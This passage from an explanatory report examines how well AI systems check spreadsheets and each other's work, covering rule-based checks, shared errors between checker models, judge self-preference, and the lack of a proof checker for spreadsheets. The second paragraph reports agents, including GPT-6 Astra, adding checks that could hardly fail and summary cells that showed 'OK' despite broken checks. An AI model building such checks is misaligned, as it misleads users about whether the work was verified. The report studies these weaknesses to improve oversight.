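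Cheng proposes combining the two approaches by having fixed rules check an LLM's formulas before the user sees them. For example, a rule could reject a formula that adds text to a number and send it back for correction. The paper does not test this, but the idea is sensible because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, however the LLM understood the request. In a related experiment that supports the idea, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found that the best systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. The best result on numerical errors in astrophysics papers was 91%, from a version of Claude that wrote and ran small programs to check the numbers instead of only reading them.

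Who designs the rules also matters. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents often added checks to their own workbooks that could hardly fail. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it fell between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Dozens of workbooks had a summary cell that showed "OK" even when some of the checks it summarized had broken. In one of them, the formula counted only cells containing the word "FAIL", so it ignored checks that had stopped working.

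### When the checker makes the same mistake

An LLM that checks another's work adds little if both misunderstand the task in the same way. In Thorne's results on the Wall task, four models gave wrong answers. Two of them, Mistral's and an old version of GPT-4, gave the same bids, £2,683.20 for granite and £2,371.20 for brick. Both bids were £748.80 too high, so the mistake was probably in the cost of labour, which is the same for either wall. A contractor who used GPT-4 to check Mistral's bids would have found that they agreed. The other two models, from Google and Meta, gave the same wrong bid as each other for brick, and their granite bids differed by only £1.20.

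Even so, agreement was good evidence on this task. Of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 models, both models were right in 120 and both were wrong in six. Two of those six pairs agreed or nearly agreed on a wrong answer, so when two models agreed, they were right 98% of the time. The rate was this high because most of the models were right. On a harder task, where more models fail, agreement would be weaker evidence.

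Poeltl and colleagues' tasks are harder. In one, agents had to work out a company's finances for every day of ten years and then answer 130 questions. Only one agent answered them all correctly. Seven misread the same question and gave the total share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the change in cash it had caused, 26.4 million. If one of the seven had checked another's answer, it could have confirmed the mistake. Some of these agents may share an underlying model, which would make their agreement less surprising.

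Repeating an audit with the same model finds fewer new errors than an independent audit would. In the study of coding rules, a single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about 50% of the natural errors. Three independent audits at that rate would find 87%, but the three actual audits found 64%. The gap was smaller for Panko's groups of three students, who found 83% when independence would have given 95%. All nine audits by the three Claude models missed the same 12 of the 47 natural errors. If the audits had been independent, the chance that all nine would miss a given error would have been about 1%, so together they would probably have missed none or one.

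Together, the audits found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that nobody could recognise as wrong without the project's history. Five is a small sample, but the result makes sense because an auditor can't detect a contradiction with history it has not seen.

Using different systems helps more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Omissions are also the errors that human inspectors find hardest to spot. Litvak did not count false alarms, and combining several systems' lists also combines their false alarms.

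A checker may also favour work that resembles its own. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that LLMs judging news summaries tended to score their own above those by other models or people, although human readers thought them equally good. Poeltl and colleagues looked for the same bias in the marking of workbooks and did not find it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 11.3 points below GPT-6 Astra when an OpenAI model was the judge, and 11.6 points below when Fable was the judge. The two findings are compatible because the models in the 2024 study judged the overall quality of a summary, while the workbooks were marked against a detailed list, which leaves less room for taste.

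It therefore seems best to use a checker from a different company and give it the original documents instead of the first model's explanation of them.

### Why a spreadsheet has no proof checker

In mathematics, it matters much less whether an AI system can check its own work. A small program can check a proof written in the language Lean, and it accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however persuasive the proof may seem. An AI system can make a thousand bad attempts without harm, because the checker rejects them.

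People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove. But the statement of a theorem is usually short, even when the proof is thousands of lines long, so experts can read the statement closely and let the program check the proof.

A spreadsheet seldom has such a statement. A program could prove that the labour formula in the wall spreadsheet always equals days times hours times wages plus 20%. If the crew size is missing from the formula, the proof will still be valid, but the bid will be too low. To rule this out, someone would have to list everything the cost of a wall depends on, and people forget things when they do that.

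The *Aqua Book* makes the same distinction between verification and validation. Grossman and Hsu could do both because they already had correct spreadsheets to compare with Claude's. They note that without a correct spreadsheet, an expert has to work out from the formulas what model the spreadsheet represents, then judge whether that model suits the situation. An ambiguous problem may have several right models.

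Some parts of a spreadsheet can be tested mechanically. A balance sheet must balance, and recorded payments should match the bank statement. But a spreadsheet can pass such tests and still calculate the wrong quantity. In the ten-year task, Excel's standard function for valuing future cash gives the company's value on 31 December 2026, while the task requires its value on 20 July 2027. If the company's value grows by 10% a year, an agent that overlooks the difference in dates will report a figure about 5% too low, even though every formula is valid and the balance sheet balances.

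Many spreadsheets can be fully tested only by comparing their figures with what happens later. The contractor can compare the $576 for labour with the wages actually paid, but by then the customer has already accepted the bid.
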